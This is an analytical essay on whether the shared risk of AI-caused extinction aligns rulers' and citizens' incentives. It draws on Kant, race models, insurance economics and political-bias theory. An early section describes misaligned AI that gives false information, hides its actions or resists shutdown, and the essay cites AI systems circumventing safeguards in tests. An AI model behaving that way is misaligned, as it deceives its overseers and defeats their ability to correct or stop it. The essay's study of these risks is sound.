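# Shared exposure to extinction and the gap between rulers' and citizens' interests in AI risk

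## The claim that rulers and citizens share the worst AI outcomes

In most wars, the rulers who make the decisions lose much less than their citizens. Human extinction would be an exception because it would kill the rulers too. Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude that rulers who understood the danger of losing control of AI would want to avoid it as much as their citizens do, and would keep an agreement not to build such AI. This shared-exposure argument would apply equally to a global war with no survivors.

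Here, a ruler is a person who decides what a state does about war or advanced AI. A citizen is an ordinary member of the state who bears the results of that decision without making it. The heads of AI companies also make decisions that affect everyone, but they are not rulers in this sense because they do not command states.

### Kant's complaint about war

The complaint that rulers start wars and leave others to bear the burden is old, and the German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave it a classic form in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant expected citizens to be very cautious about war if it required their consent, because they would have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. He thought war was "the easiest thing in the world to decide upon" where the subjects have no say, because the ruler owns the state, is not one of its members, and gives up none of his dinners,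 hunts, country houses or court festivities when it goes to war.

Kant also wrote that thousands of people stand ready to die for a sovereign in a cause that does not concern them, while the sovereign faces no physical danger. In a footnote, he told of a Bulgarian prince who turned down the Greek emperor's offer to settle their quarrel by a duel. The prince replied that a smith who has tongs does not pull hot iron from the fire with his bare hands.

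Kant wanted the people who suffer in a war to decide whether to fight it, through what he called a republican constitution, meaning representative government with the executive separate from the legislature. Extinction would close the gap between rulers' and citizens' interests in a different way, because the rulers would die too, whether they were dictators or elected presidents. That matters to anyone hoping for an agreement between states as differently governed as the United States and China.

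Kant considered a war that destroys both sides. He wrote that such a war would bring perpetual peace "only in the vast burial ground of the human race", and he wanted to ban every means that leads to it. He did not suggest that rulers' fear for their own lives would be enough to prevent it.

### How AI could put everyone at risk

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This can happen only if the systems are able to undermine human control, they tend to use that ability, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity. Misalignment makes that tendency more likely, because a system might give false information, hide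 what it is doing or resist shutdown to keep pursuing its own goal. If the system were also superintelligent, people might have no way to stop it.

Some experts regard extinction as plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Loss of control also need not mean extinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it to include both people passively handing over control and AI systems actively undermining it. If a society slowly gave up its decisions to machines, many people might survive, some of them much better off than others. The shared-exposure argument in its pure form therefore applies only to outcomes that kill everyone.

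### The thesis and its advocates

The argument runs in three steps:

1. Extinction kills the ruler too.
2. Nothing can compensate the ruler for it.
3. Rulers and citizens therefore agree about the downside of the gamble, and differ mainly about the upside.

A king who loses an ordinary war may still have his money, his guards and a comfortable place of exile, but none of these would help him if AI caused human extinction. On this thesis, the shared risk of extinction removes only the advantage Kant complained of, that the ruler is safe if things go wrong. Rulers and citizens would still differ in what they stand to gain, because a ruler whose state was first to control a superintelligence might gain a kind of power that no ordinary citizen would share. The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli measure this sort of imbalance with a ratio they call political bias.

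Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the idea to an international ban on superintelligence in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In response to the worry that some government would cheat, they write that leaders who expect the technology to kill them and their children will sincerely keep a treaty and help enforce it. They give the example of North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear holocaust.

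Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on leaders' fear for their own lives, which depends on leaders believing that building superintelligence would be fatal. They do not count on every leader believing this, so they also want monitoring and accept that the treaty's members may have to use military force against a state that goes ahead anyway. They argue that if the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all thought their own survival was at stake, even a ruler who disagreed would probably not want to test that coalition.

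The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reaches a similar conclusion. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called this a "suicide race". Unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, a suicide race is lost by both sides as soon as either one finishes. He argues that a system better than people at thinking in general would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly, and that nobody has a reliable way to predict it, control it or give it goals that match our own. The country that built it first would therefore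 have no more control over it than the country that came second.

Whether Tegmark's label is right depends on how likely loss of control is. If a government has a good chance of keeping control, the race could have a winner.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body. In their joint statement, which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they warned of serious risks to safety and security and cited AI systems that had circumvented safeguards in tests. The statement is some evidence that heads of government take the subject seriously, but only weak evidence that they fear for their own lives, since a leader gives up very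 little by signing it.

### Same exposure, same ranking, same choice

The fact that rulers would also die in an extinction does not show that they would choose what their citizens would choose. That conclusion involves three claims, each of which can be true while the next is false. The first is that rulers and citizens have the same exposure, meaning that the same harm falls on both. The second is that they have the same ranking, meaning that both put the possible outcomes in the same order, with extinction last. The third is that they make the same choice, meaning that, given the odds, both would take the gamble or both would refuse it.

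A ruler and a citizen who would both die in an AI catastrophe may still rank it differently, because they value the alternatives differently. The citizen may think life under a foreign power is bad but far better than death. A ruler who expects that power to put him on trial may think it is about as bad as death, so he may not clearly rank the catastrophe last.

Choices more often depart from rankings of outcomes, because they also depend on the odds, the size of the gains and what rivals do. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts modeled the effect of rivals with deliberately simple numbers in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two players each decide whether to build, and building reduces a player's payoff by 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10 units. In the suicide race, building by either player destroys everything,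 so each player loses 10 units, plus the 1 unit for building if it built. Grace then set the chance of destruction at one half, which gives payoffs midway between those of the two races.

| Chance of extinction if anyone builds | Neither builds | One builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (arms race) | 0 each | Builder +9, other −10 | −1 each |
| One half | 0 each | Builder −1, other −10 | −6 each |
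| Certain (suicide race) | 0 each | Builder −11, other −10 | −11 each |

In the arms race a player does better by building, no matter what the other does, while in the suicide race building is always a mistake. With even odds of extinction, a player does best by copying the other, holding back if the other holds back (0 is better than −1) and building if the other builds (−6 is better than −10). The players' values and their shared exposure to extinction are the same in those two cases, and only their expectations about each other differ.

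With the same payoffs and a chance of extinction *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 45 percent. Building when the other side is already building is worth −1 − 10*p*, against −10 for holding back, so building is the better choice until *p* reaches 90 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, two players would both stop if they trusted each other and both carry on if they didn't. Grace invented the payoffs for illustration, so the percentages don't apply to the real world. She also made conquest as bad as extinction, with a loss of 10 units for each, which few citizens would accept. A citizen who put the loss from conquest at 2 units would want to match a rival's program only while the risk of extinction was below 50 percent.

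David Tan, a finance scholar, built a more formal version, and his conclusion is gloomier. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modeled two states deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *π* the chance that it is aligned, *D* the cost of catastrophe to each state, *I* the cost of deployment, and *S* the follower's share of the prize. The payoffs are then:

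- leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares the two positions. The state will deploy once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), which does not depend on *D*. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the values of *V* between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

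Suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs 1 and the chance of alignment is one half. Each state will then deploy once the prize is worth more than 2, however bad a catastrophe would be. But deployment has a negative expected payoff until the prize is worth 12 if catastrophe costs 10, and until it is worth 102 if catastrophe costs 100. A worse catastrophe therefore lowers the expected payoff from deployment without making states deploy any sooner.

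The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* puts the idea in ordinary language: states keep racing because they consider certain defeat worse than a risk of catastrophe. The comparison with nuclear weapons also exposes a weakness in the North Korean example. A state that does not launch its nuclear weapons can expect to survive if the other side also holds back, and Tan shows that in such a standoff a larger disaster makes a first strike less attractive. But declining to build AGI does not protect a state if its rival builds one that goes wrong.

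Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that somebody will deploy. The follower's payoff already includes the leader's gamble, and the comparison leaves out a world in which both states hold back. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. So the size of the catastrophe can matter a great deal, provided each side believes that restraint by one will bring restraint by the other. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have good reason to insist on monitoring and enforcement, because two rulers who both dread extinction may still be unable to act on that fear if neither can see what the other is doing.

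Fear of catastrophe can even give a state more reason to race. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's gains by going first, and it gains more the worse the catastrophe would be. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of AI company heads, who have justified joining the race by citing their rivals' carelessness.

None of these traps requires a conflict between rulers and their own citizens. Citizens who expected a foreign rival to build AI regardless might urge their government to build it first, for the same reasons the government has. Two states can race even if, in each state, rulers and citizens have the same interests, so we can't infer from a race whether rulers value their citizens' survival. We may not even be able to infer the rulers' own interests, because people can race when racing is bad for them, as Grace (2026) points out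 in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

### Four ways the gap can reopen

The argument can fail in four ways even between a ruler and citizens of the same state. First, a catastrophe might kill or disempower many people but not everyone, and rulers are better placed than most to stay alive or in power. Second, a ruler with a bunker might expect to survive a disaster that would kill nearly everyone outside it. Third, a ruler for whom losing power is as bad as death has little more to fear from extinction than from defeat, and may gamble with everyone's lives to avoid being overthrown. Fourth, a ruler who does not believe in the danger will not be restrained by it, even if it is real. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves concede that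 a leader who saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to take the gamble.

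## Why no one can insure against extinction

The shared-exposure argument depends on the claim that nothing can compensate a ruler for extinction. People usually prepare for a possible disaster by arranging compensation, as rulers do when they keep money abroad. The economics of insurance helps explain why such arrangements fail against extinction and what a ruler could do instead.

Insurance moves wealth from situations in which things go well to situations in which they go badly. Economists call these situations states of the world. As Spence and Zeckhauser explain in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, the parties to an insurance contract agree that the lucky will transfer resources to the unlucky. When a house burns down, premiums from people whose houses are still standing pay to rebuild it.

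### Market insurance, self-insurance and self-protection

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished market insurance, which people buy from others, from self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, and self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods* (Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt, 2010) gives the example of a homeowner worried about burglars. A safe is self-insurance because it limits what a burglar can take, and an alarm is self-protection because it makes a burglary less likely.

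Suppose the homeowner has $10,000 of jewelry and a 10 percent chance of losing it all this year. An insurer that only wanted to break even would charge $1,000 for full coverage. Suppose also that a safe and an alarm cost $300 each. The safe cuts the loss to $4,000, and the alarm cuts the chance of a burglary to 4 percent.

| Choice | Chance of burglary | Cost if there is no burglary | Cost if there is a burglary | Average cost |
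|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | $0 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Market insurance | 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Safe (self-insurance) | 10% | $300 | $4,300 | $700 |
| Alarm (self-protection) | 4% | $300 | $10,300 | $700 |

The safe and the alarm have the same average cost, but only the safe helps once a burglar gets in. After a burglary, a homeowner with an alarm is $300 worse off than one who took no precautions.

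People who stand to lose less from a bad outcome have less reason to prevent it. Ehrlich and Becker, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, say market insurance will usually discourage self-protection if insurers can't see how careful their customers are, because it narrows the difference between good and bad outcomes. Economists call this moral hazard. The fully insured homeowner pays $1,000 whether or not a burglar comes, so an alarm is worth buying only if it lowers the premium. Kant similarly complained that a king who keeps his country houses after a lost war has little reason to avoid war.

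*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire 2008) applies the same ideas to whole countries, which usually cannot buy market insurance. Its example is an island that floods every other year. Six-foot dikes reduce this to every sixth year, and 15-foot dikes to every eleventh. The island can also stockpile food. Without dikes, it must save a pound of food in each dry year for every pound it will need in the next flood. With six-foot dikes, it needs to save only a fifth of a pound in each of the five dry years between floods.

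Dikes therefore make the stockpile cheaper. Ihori and McGuire show that a government that overlooks this, and can stockpile at a fair price, will build no dikes at all. They conclude that governments focus too much on cushioning disasters and too little on making them less likely. No stockpile would help against extinction, so a government that understood the danger would have to concentrate on prevention.

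### Why an insurance policy against extinction would be worthless

An insurer can pay for a burned house because few of the houses it insures burn in the same year. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, note that insurance at a fair price requires a large group of insurers whose total wealth stays the same whatever happens. Lohse and colleagues give the example of a dam on an island, whose failure would hurt nearly everyone there at once. The islanders could not cover one another's losses, but an insurer on the mainland could. Human extinction would leave no insurer anywhere to pay.

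There would also be no one to receive the money. Insurance normally makes sense because a dollar is worth more to people after a loss, when they are poorer. But Cook and Graham explain that a dollar paid if a person lives is not the same good as a dollar paid if the person dies. Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of money depends on what has happened as well as on how much of it a person has.

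Cook and Graham developed a theory of irreplaceable goods, such as family snapshots, good health or a person's life, for which no market sells an equivalent. Let *W* be a person's wealth, *U*ₖ(*W*) the person's well-being if they keep the good, and *U*ₗ(*W*) their well-being if they lose it. The good then has two possible values:

- Compensation, *C*, is the smallest payment that would make up for losing it: *U*ₗ(*W* + *C*) = *U*ₖ(*W*).
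- Ransom, *R*, is the most the person would pay to keep it: *U*ₗ(*W*) = *U*ₖ(*W* − *R*).

Compensation and ransom are equal for something replaceable, but the compensation for a life may be infinite. After extinction, money would buy nothing, so no payment *C* would raise *U*ₗ or be enough. The ransom is still limited, because nobody can pay more than they have.

At fair prices, people buy insurance until an extra dollar is worth as much to them after the loss as without it. If a dollar is worth nothing after extinction, there is no reason to buy extinction insurance. Ordinary life insurance makes sense because the policyholder cares about the survivors. Cook and Graham point out that a household would insure each member for roughly what that person contributes financially. Someone with nobody to provide for might prefer an annuity, which pays only while its owner is alive.

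A person who would refuse any sum to die for certain may still pay only a limited amount for a little more safety. Cook and Graham show that the value to use for small reductions in risk lies between the ransom and the compensation, so it can be finite even if the compensation is infinite. For example, someone who would pay $50,000 to reduce their chance of death by one percentage point values their life, for this purpose, at about $5 million.

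Nothing can compensate a ruler for extinction itself, but he might accept a small risk of it in return for a large gain that he would enjoy if he survived.

### Can financial markets price or hedge extinction?

Investors can't buy useful insurance against extinction, but their fear of it could still affect what they do with their money. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that this fear should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to pay more to attract lenders. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to make everyone much richer, because they would again have little reason to save.

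In a blog post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish express this with a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, including for their chance of dying, *g* is economic growth, and *σ* measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time. If *ρ* is 1 percent, *σ* is 1 and growth is 2 percent, the interest rate is 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent would raise it to 31 percent. Adding a 5 percent annual chance of extinction to *ρ* would instead raise it from 3 to about 8 percent.

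The real interest rate on 30-year US government debt was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues inferred from this that markets either did not expect AI to cause extinction or explosive growth in the next 30 to 50 years, or were badly wrong.

They found almost no direct evidence on how interest rates respond to extinction risk, so they relied on studies of individuals for that half of the argument. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but a whole economy might not respond the same way.

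Low interest rates are also weak evidence that well-informed investors feel safe. An investor who foresees extinction gains little by betting on it, because money that arrives afterwards is worthless. The bet would pay off only if many other people became frightened and pushed interest rates up while there was still time to spend the profit. If a few worried investors saved less, they would hardly affect the world's supply of savings.

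Even the link between growth and interest rates is uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University that models an economy where people differ in how they share in AI's gains. In his main results, AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In a simple model, the average release would correspond to a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome. That outcome could be extinction or a world so rich that money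 hardly matters, since a bond's payout would be worthless in either case. The fall in yields could also reflect lower expected growth, more saving by wealthy households or better prospects for the government's finances, so we can't infer from it how much investors fear extinction.

The theory Andrews and Farboodi use also explains why investors can't hedge against extinction by swapping one asset for another. Suppose the chance that humanity survives until 2050 falls from 100 to 90 percent and nothing else changes. Every asset that pays out only in 2050, whether a bond or a share, then loses a tenth of its value, so investors gain nothing by exchanging one for another.

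An investor who fears extinction could take out a long loan and spend the money now. That would make the remaining years more pleasant, but it would provide nothing after extinction and leave a debt if the world survived. Chow and colleagues suggest a better use for cheap loans. Philanthropists who think markets underestimate AI could borrow to fund AI safety work, which would be self-protection.

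### What rulers fall back on

Self-insurance has worked well for rulers. Kaiser Wilhelm II fled to the Netherlands in November 1918, at the end of a war that had killed about two million German soldiers, and lived there in comfort until his death in 1941. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines had a fortune in Swiss banks when he fled to Hawaii in 1986, and his son became president in 2022. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet's government decreed an amnesty in 1978 for most crimes committed since his coup, and he remained commander of the army for eight years after he gave up the presidency. Such arrangements sometimes don't work, and some rulers die violently after losing office, but having them makes failure less frightening.

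| Fallback | What it requires | After extinction | After a nuclear war with survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exile | A country willing to take the ruler | Gone | Possible, if a country escaped the worst and would have him |
| Wealth abroad | People who will accept it as payment | Worthless | Bank deposits might be lost, while farmland far from the fighting might gain value |
| Amnesty | Successors who keep the promise | Useless | Doubtful, because survivors might not honor it |
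| Family succession | Living heirs and a state to inherit | Gone | Heirs might survive, perhaps without a state |
| A place in history | People who remember | Gone | Survives, though probably as blame |

Exile, foreign wealth and amnesty help only a ruler who outlives his failure, but a ruler can care about his family and reputation even if he expects to die. One who would risk assassination for his dynasty or his cause would still have reason to fear extinction, which would destroy both. Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal to leaders' concern for their children, as well as for their own lives, is therefore sensible. It would not move every ruler, because one who expected a reward in an afterlife, or who regarded AI as a worthy heir to humanity, might not think that everything was lost.

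Global nuclear war is a less clear case because some people and places might survive it. Investors seem to have considered this during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Chow and colleagues report that shares in companies headquartered in cities more likely to be Soviet targets did worse than others. If investors had expected a war to destroy everything, they would have had little reason to distinguish between cities.

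While the risk of extinction discourages saving, the risk of a disaster that people expect to survive can encourage it, because they may badly need safe assets afterwards. Those assets become more valuable, and interest rates tend to fall. But the few studies of Cold War households found that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less, as if they did not expect to need the money. Chow and colleagues warn that this research has severe limitations.

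A ruler could self-insure against nuclear war with a shelter or a farm in a distant country. Either would reduce his own loss but not his citizens'. Nuclear war might therefore narrow the gap that Kant complained about without closing it.

### Lowering the risk for everyone

A ruler who can't insure himself against extinction can still try to make it less likely, for example by funding safety research, monitoring AI projects or agreeing with other states not to build dangerous systems. Unlike hiring a bodyguard, which protects only the ruler, lowering the risk of extinction is what economists call a public good, because it protects everyone, including people who contributed nothing to it. Even a selfish ruler would therefore protect his citizens by reducing this risk to himself.

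He might still do too little. Lohse and colleagues model *n* identical people who can each contribute to a total, *C*, that lowers the probability of disaster, *p*(*C*). Let *U*₁ be a person's well-being without the disaster, *U*₂ their well-being with it, and *EU*′ the expected value to them of an extra dollar. People who act separately contribute until

−*p*′(*C*)(*U*₁ − *U*₂) / *EU*′ = 1

where −*p*′(*C*) is the reduction in risk from the last dollar. The best total for the group satisfies

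−*n* · *p*′(*C*)(*U*₁ − *U*₂) / *EU*′ = 1

The only difference is *n*, the number of contributors. With ten contributors, each stops giving when another dollar would bring them only a dollar of benefit, even though it would bring ten dollars of benefit to the group.

Lohse and colleagues also find that people contribute more when they have no market insurance, as moral hazard would suggest. But in a large enough group, free-riding reduces contributions by more than the lack of insurance raises them. Their comparison assumes that each person's loss is independent of everyone else's, which is not true of extinction. Free-riding is still a problem for extinction, because the two formulas above don't need that assumption. Without insurance, each person's calculation depends only on their own chance of loss.

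Muermann and Kunreuther (2008), in *Self-Protection and Insurance With Interdependencies*, study people whose carelessness can spread harm to others. When these people can't coordinate, they invest too little in self-protection. Limiting their insurance can partly correct this, for example with a deductible that makes them bear some of each loss. Because no one can insure against extinction, a ruler would bear all of his own loss, which should make him more careful, but he still wouldn't bear anyone else's.

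The burden may also be very uneven between countries. Ihori and McGuire find that one of two allied countries can end up providing all the security for both. The free-riding country is then better off than it would be alone, while the provider gains nothing from the alliance.

Rulers differ from the contributors in these models in ways that could help. Only a few governments may be able to affect the risk from advanced AI, so each has less reason to assume that others will deal with it. Rulers also spend other people's money, so a selfish ruler who fears extinction might gladly fund safety research, since taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost. He would be less willing to stop a promising AI project if that meant giving up power he expected to enjoy.

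Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that society invests far too little in AI safety and alignment, although their estimates of how much risk is acceptable depend heavily on how much people dislike risk. Free-riding could cause this underinvestment even if every ruler were afraid, and so could disbelief in the danger. The underinvestment therefore doesn't show that rulers are indifferent to their own deaths.

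## How unequal gains keep rulers' and citizens' choices apart

People who would all die in the same catastrophe can still disagree about whether to risk it, because some would gain much more than others if things went well. The theory of political bias explains how such differences can lead to ordinary wars. With small changes, its model also covers a contest that might kill everyone.

### Political bias in ordinary wars

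Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, describe two countries, *i* and *j*, that go to war if either one wants to. One person decides for each country, who might be a monarch, a general or the median voter in a democracy. The model uses these quantities:

- *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ are the wealth of the two countries.
- *C* is the share of its own wealth that each country uses up by fighting, whether it wins or loses.
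- *G* is the share of the loser's wealth that the winner takes.
- *p* is the chance that country *j* wins.
- *a* is the share of country *j*'s wealth that its leader controls, and so puts at risk.
- *a*′ is the leader's share of whatever the country wins.
- *B* = *a*′ / *a* is the leader's political bias.

The leader of country *j* wants war if

*B* · *p* · *G* · *w*ᵢ > [*C* + (1 − *p*) · *G*] · *w*ⱼ

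The left side is the expected gain from war and the right side the expected loss. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. Fighting uses up 10 percent of a country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. Country *j* then expects to gain 20 (half of 40) and lose 30 (10 from the fighting, plus half of 40). A leader with a bias of 1 weighs these amounts as the country does and keeps the peace, but a leader with a bias above 1.5 attacks.

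A leader's bias depends only on the ratio of his share of the gains from war to his share of the risk. A dictator who owns half the country and would take half the spoils has a ratio of 1, so he has the same view of war as a shopkeeper who owns a millionth of the country and would get a millionth of the spoils. A leader is biased when the two shares differ, for example because victory would bring him power or fame. Democratic leaders can be biased too, if a war would help them win an election. The ratio can also fall below 1, as it might for a politician who expects voters to remove him after a defeat.

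### Paying to avoid a war

Jackson and Morelli's best-known result is that two unbiased leaders never need to fight if one country can pay the other and the recipient can bind itself to keep the peace. War destroys wealth, so peace always leaves more for the two sides to divide.

Suppose country *j* has wealth of 50 and country *i* has 100, with the same odds and costs as before. The poor country expects to gain 20 from a war and lose 15, so it wants to attack. The rich country expects to gain 10 and lose 30. If the rich country pays the poor one any amount between 5 and 20, both are better off than they would be with a war.

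Without a binding promise, the poor country could take a payment of 7 from the rich one and attack anyway, because it would still expect to gain 18.6 and lose only 17.1. A bigger payment might satisfy it, but might also make it stronger. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 8 keeps the peace but a payment of 10 leads to war, because the larger sum raises the recipient's chance of winning to three-quarters. A government that gave a rival advanced AI chips in return for restraint could run into the same problem.

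Jackson and Morelli suggest that this "unbiased peace" could explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if their leaders tend to be less biased than dictators. The republics Kant described would then have a reason to avoid war even if their citizens felt no affection for foreigners. But payments can fail when leaders are biased. In the example with two equally rich countries, if both leaders have a bias of 3, each would rather fight than pay the other enough to prevent a war.

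Citizens may even want a biased leader. If only one of those two leaders has a bias of 3, the other country will pay 10 to avoid a war, which leaves the hawkish leader's citizens better off. Citizens may therefore have chosen some of the gap between their rulers' interests and their own. That choice is dangerous if they misjudge the situation. Jackson and Morelli consider a leader who is hawkish enough to extract the largest possible payment when the winner of a war would take 40 percent of the loser's wealth. They show that this leader will go to war if the share turns out to be 60 percent.

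### Adding a chance that everyone dies

Jackson and Morelli did not consider a war that kills everyone. The extension below, which is not theirs, makes two changes to their model.

First, let *q* be the chance that the contest causes extinction. Second, let *e* be the share of the country's wealth that the leader enjoys in peacetime. Jackson and Morelli use *a* both for what a leader has and for what he puts at risk, but Kant's king has many palaces and expects to keep them even if he loses a war. For him, *a* is smaller than *e*. The leader of country *j* now wants the contest if

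(1 − *q*) · [*a*′*pGw*ᵢ − *a*(*C* + (1 − *p*)*G*)*w*ⱼ] > *q* · *e* · *w*ⱼ

The left side is the chance that people survive the contest, multiplied by the net gain if they do. The right side is the loss from extinction, which takes everything from the leader and from every citizen.

The table applies this to the two equally rich countries, counting what each person has in peacetime as 100. The sheltered king gets an ordinary share of the spoils but bears only a third of his share of the losses, while the conqueror takes three times his share of the spoils and bears his full share of the losses. The last column gives the break-even risk, the highest chance of extinction at which the person would still want the contest.

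| Person | Expected gain | Expected loss if people survive | Political bias | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 20 | 30 | 1 | None (opposes the war anyway) |
| Sheltered king | 20 | 10 | 3 | 9% |
| Conqueror | 60 | 30 | 3 | 23% |

The king and the conqueror have the same bias, so they would choose the same ordinary wars. A risk of extinction deters the king much sooner than the conqueror, because it takes away the king's safety, while the conqueror can still hope for a larger prize if people survive. Sharing the danger therefore largely answers Kant's complaint about sheltered kings, but it does much less to restrain a ruler who is after an unusually large prize.

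A risk of extinction also makes a bargain more valuable to unbiased leaders. An ordinary war between the two countries would destroy 20 of their combined wealth of 200. If the war also carried a 20 percent chance of extinction, the expected loss would rise to 56.

In an AI race, the payment could be a share of the winner's gains, which Tan proposes as one way to stop states from deploying AI when they expect it to leave them worse off. The share would have to be large. If deployment costs 1, the chance of alignment is one half and each state would lose 10 in a catastrophe, Tan's formulas imply that the state that comes second needs about 45 percent of the gains. If each state would lose 100, it needs 49.5 percent. Even an equal split between states would not determine how a ruler divides his state's half with his citizens.

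### The break-even risk

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for a government deciding whether to build superintelligence. Let a person's death have a value of 0, their present life a value of *u*₀, and their life after success a value of *u*₁. If the project kills everyone with probability *x*, its expected value to that person is (1 − *x*) · *u*₁. They will prefer it to the present as long as this is more than *u*₀, which means as long as

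*x* < 1 − *u*₀ / *u*₁

The right side is their break-even risk. Here are three people who would all die if the project failed:

| Person | Present life | Life after success | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 10 | 11 | 9% |
| Ambitious ruler | 10 | 15 | 33% |
| Contented ruler | 20 | 21 | 5% |

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent, the ambitious ruler wants to go ahead and the citizen doesn't. At 7 percent, the citizen wants to go ahead and the contented ruler doesn't. So a ruler and a citizen who are equally exposed to the risk can still differ in how much of it they will accept, and the ruler may be the more cautious of the two.

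The formula does not require comparing a ruler's happiness with a citizen's, because only the ratio of *u*₀ to *u*₁ matters. Multiplying all of one person's values by 10 would leave their break-even risk unchanged. The contented ruler is cautious because success would improve his life by only a twentieth. Kant thought a king's comforts made him careless about war, but they also give him reason not to gamble with his life if superintelligence could add little to them.

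The formula covers only a choice between the present and a gamble that ends in success or extinction. Either a chance of surviving the disaster or the prospect of defeat by a rival would raise the break-even risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they saw falling behind a rival as unacceptable.

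### How risk aversion changes the answer

The values in the table above are invented. Economists who want realistic ones have to decide how much better life becomes as people get richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a standard formula for the value of a year in which a person consumes an amount *c*:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

The number *γ* measures risk aversion, and *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death. When *γ* is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. When *γ* is above 1, well-being can never exceed *ū*, however much the person consumes.

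Jones sets *ū* so that a year of life is worth six times an average American's annual consumption, based on estimates of about $250,000 for a year of life and about $40,000 for consumption per person. If *γ* is 2 and average consumption counts as 1, a year of life at present has a value of 6 and the best possible year has a value of 7. So a person with average consumption should accept a risk of death of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14 percent, in exchange for infinite wealth but no extra years of life.

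With Jones's values, the break-even formula gives a rough comparison of three people. The first is a citizen whose consumption would double. The second is a ruler who now consumes as much as an average citizen and would consume a thousand times as much after success. The third is a ruler who already consumes 100 times the average and would also get a thousandfold increase.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Citizen | Ruler starting at the average | Ruler already rich |
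|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% | 39% |
| 2 | 8% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | Less than 0.001% |

At low risk aversion, both rulers would accept far more danger than the citizen. At higher risk aversion, the first ruler would accept close to the same danger as the citizen, because most of his thousandfold gain is worth little to him. The rich ruler would accept far less than the citizen, because he already has nearly all the benefit money can give him.

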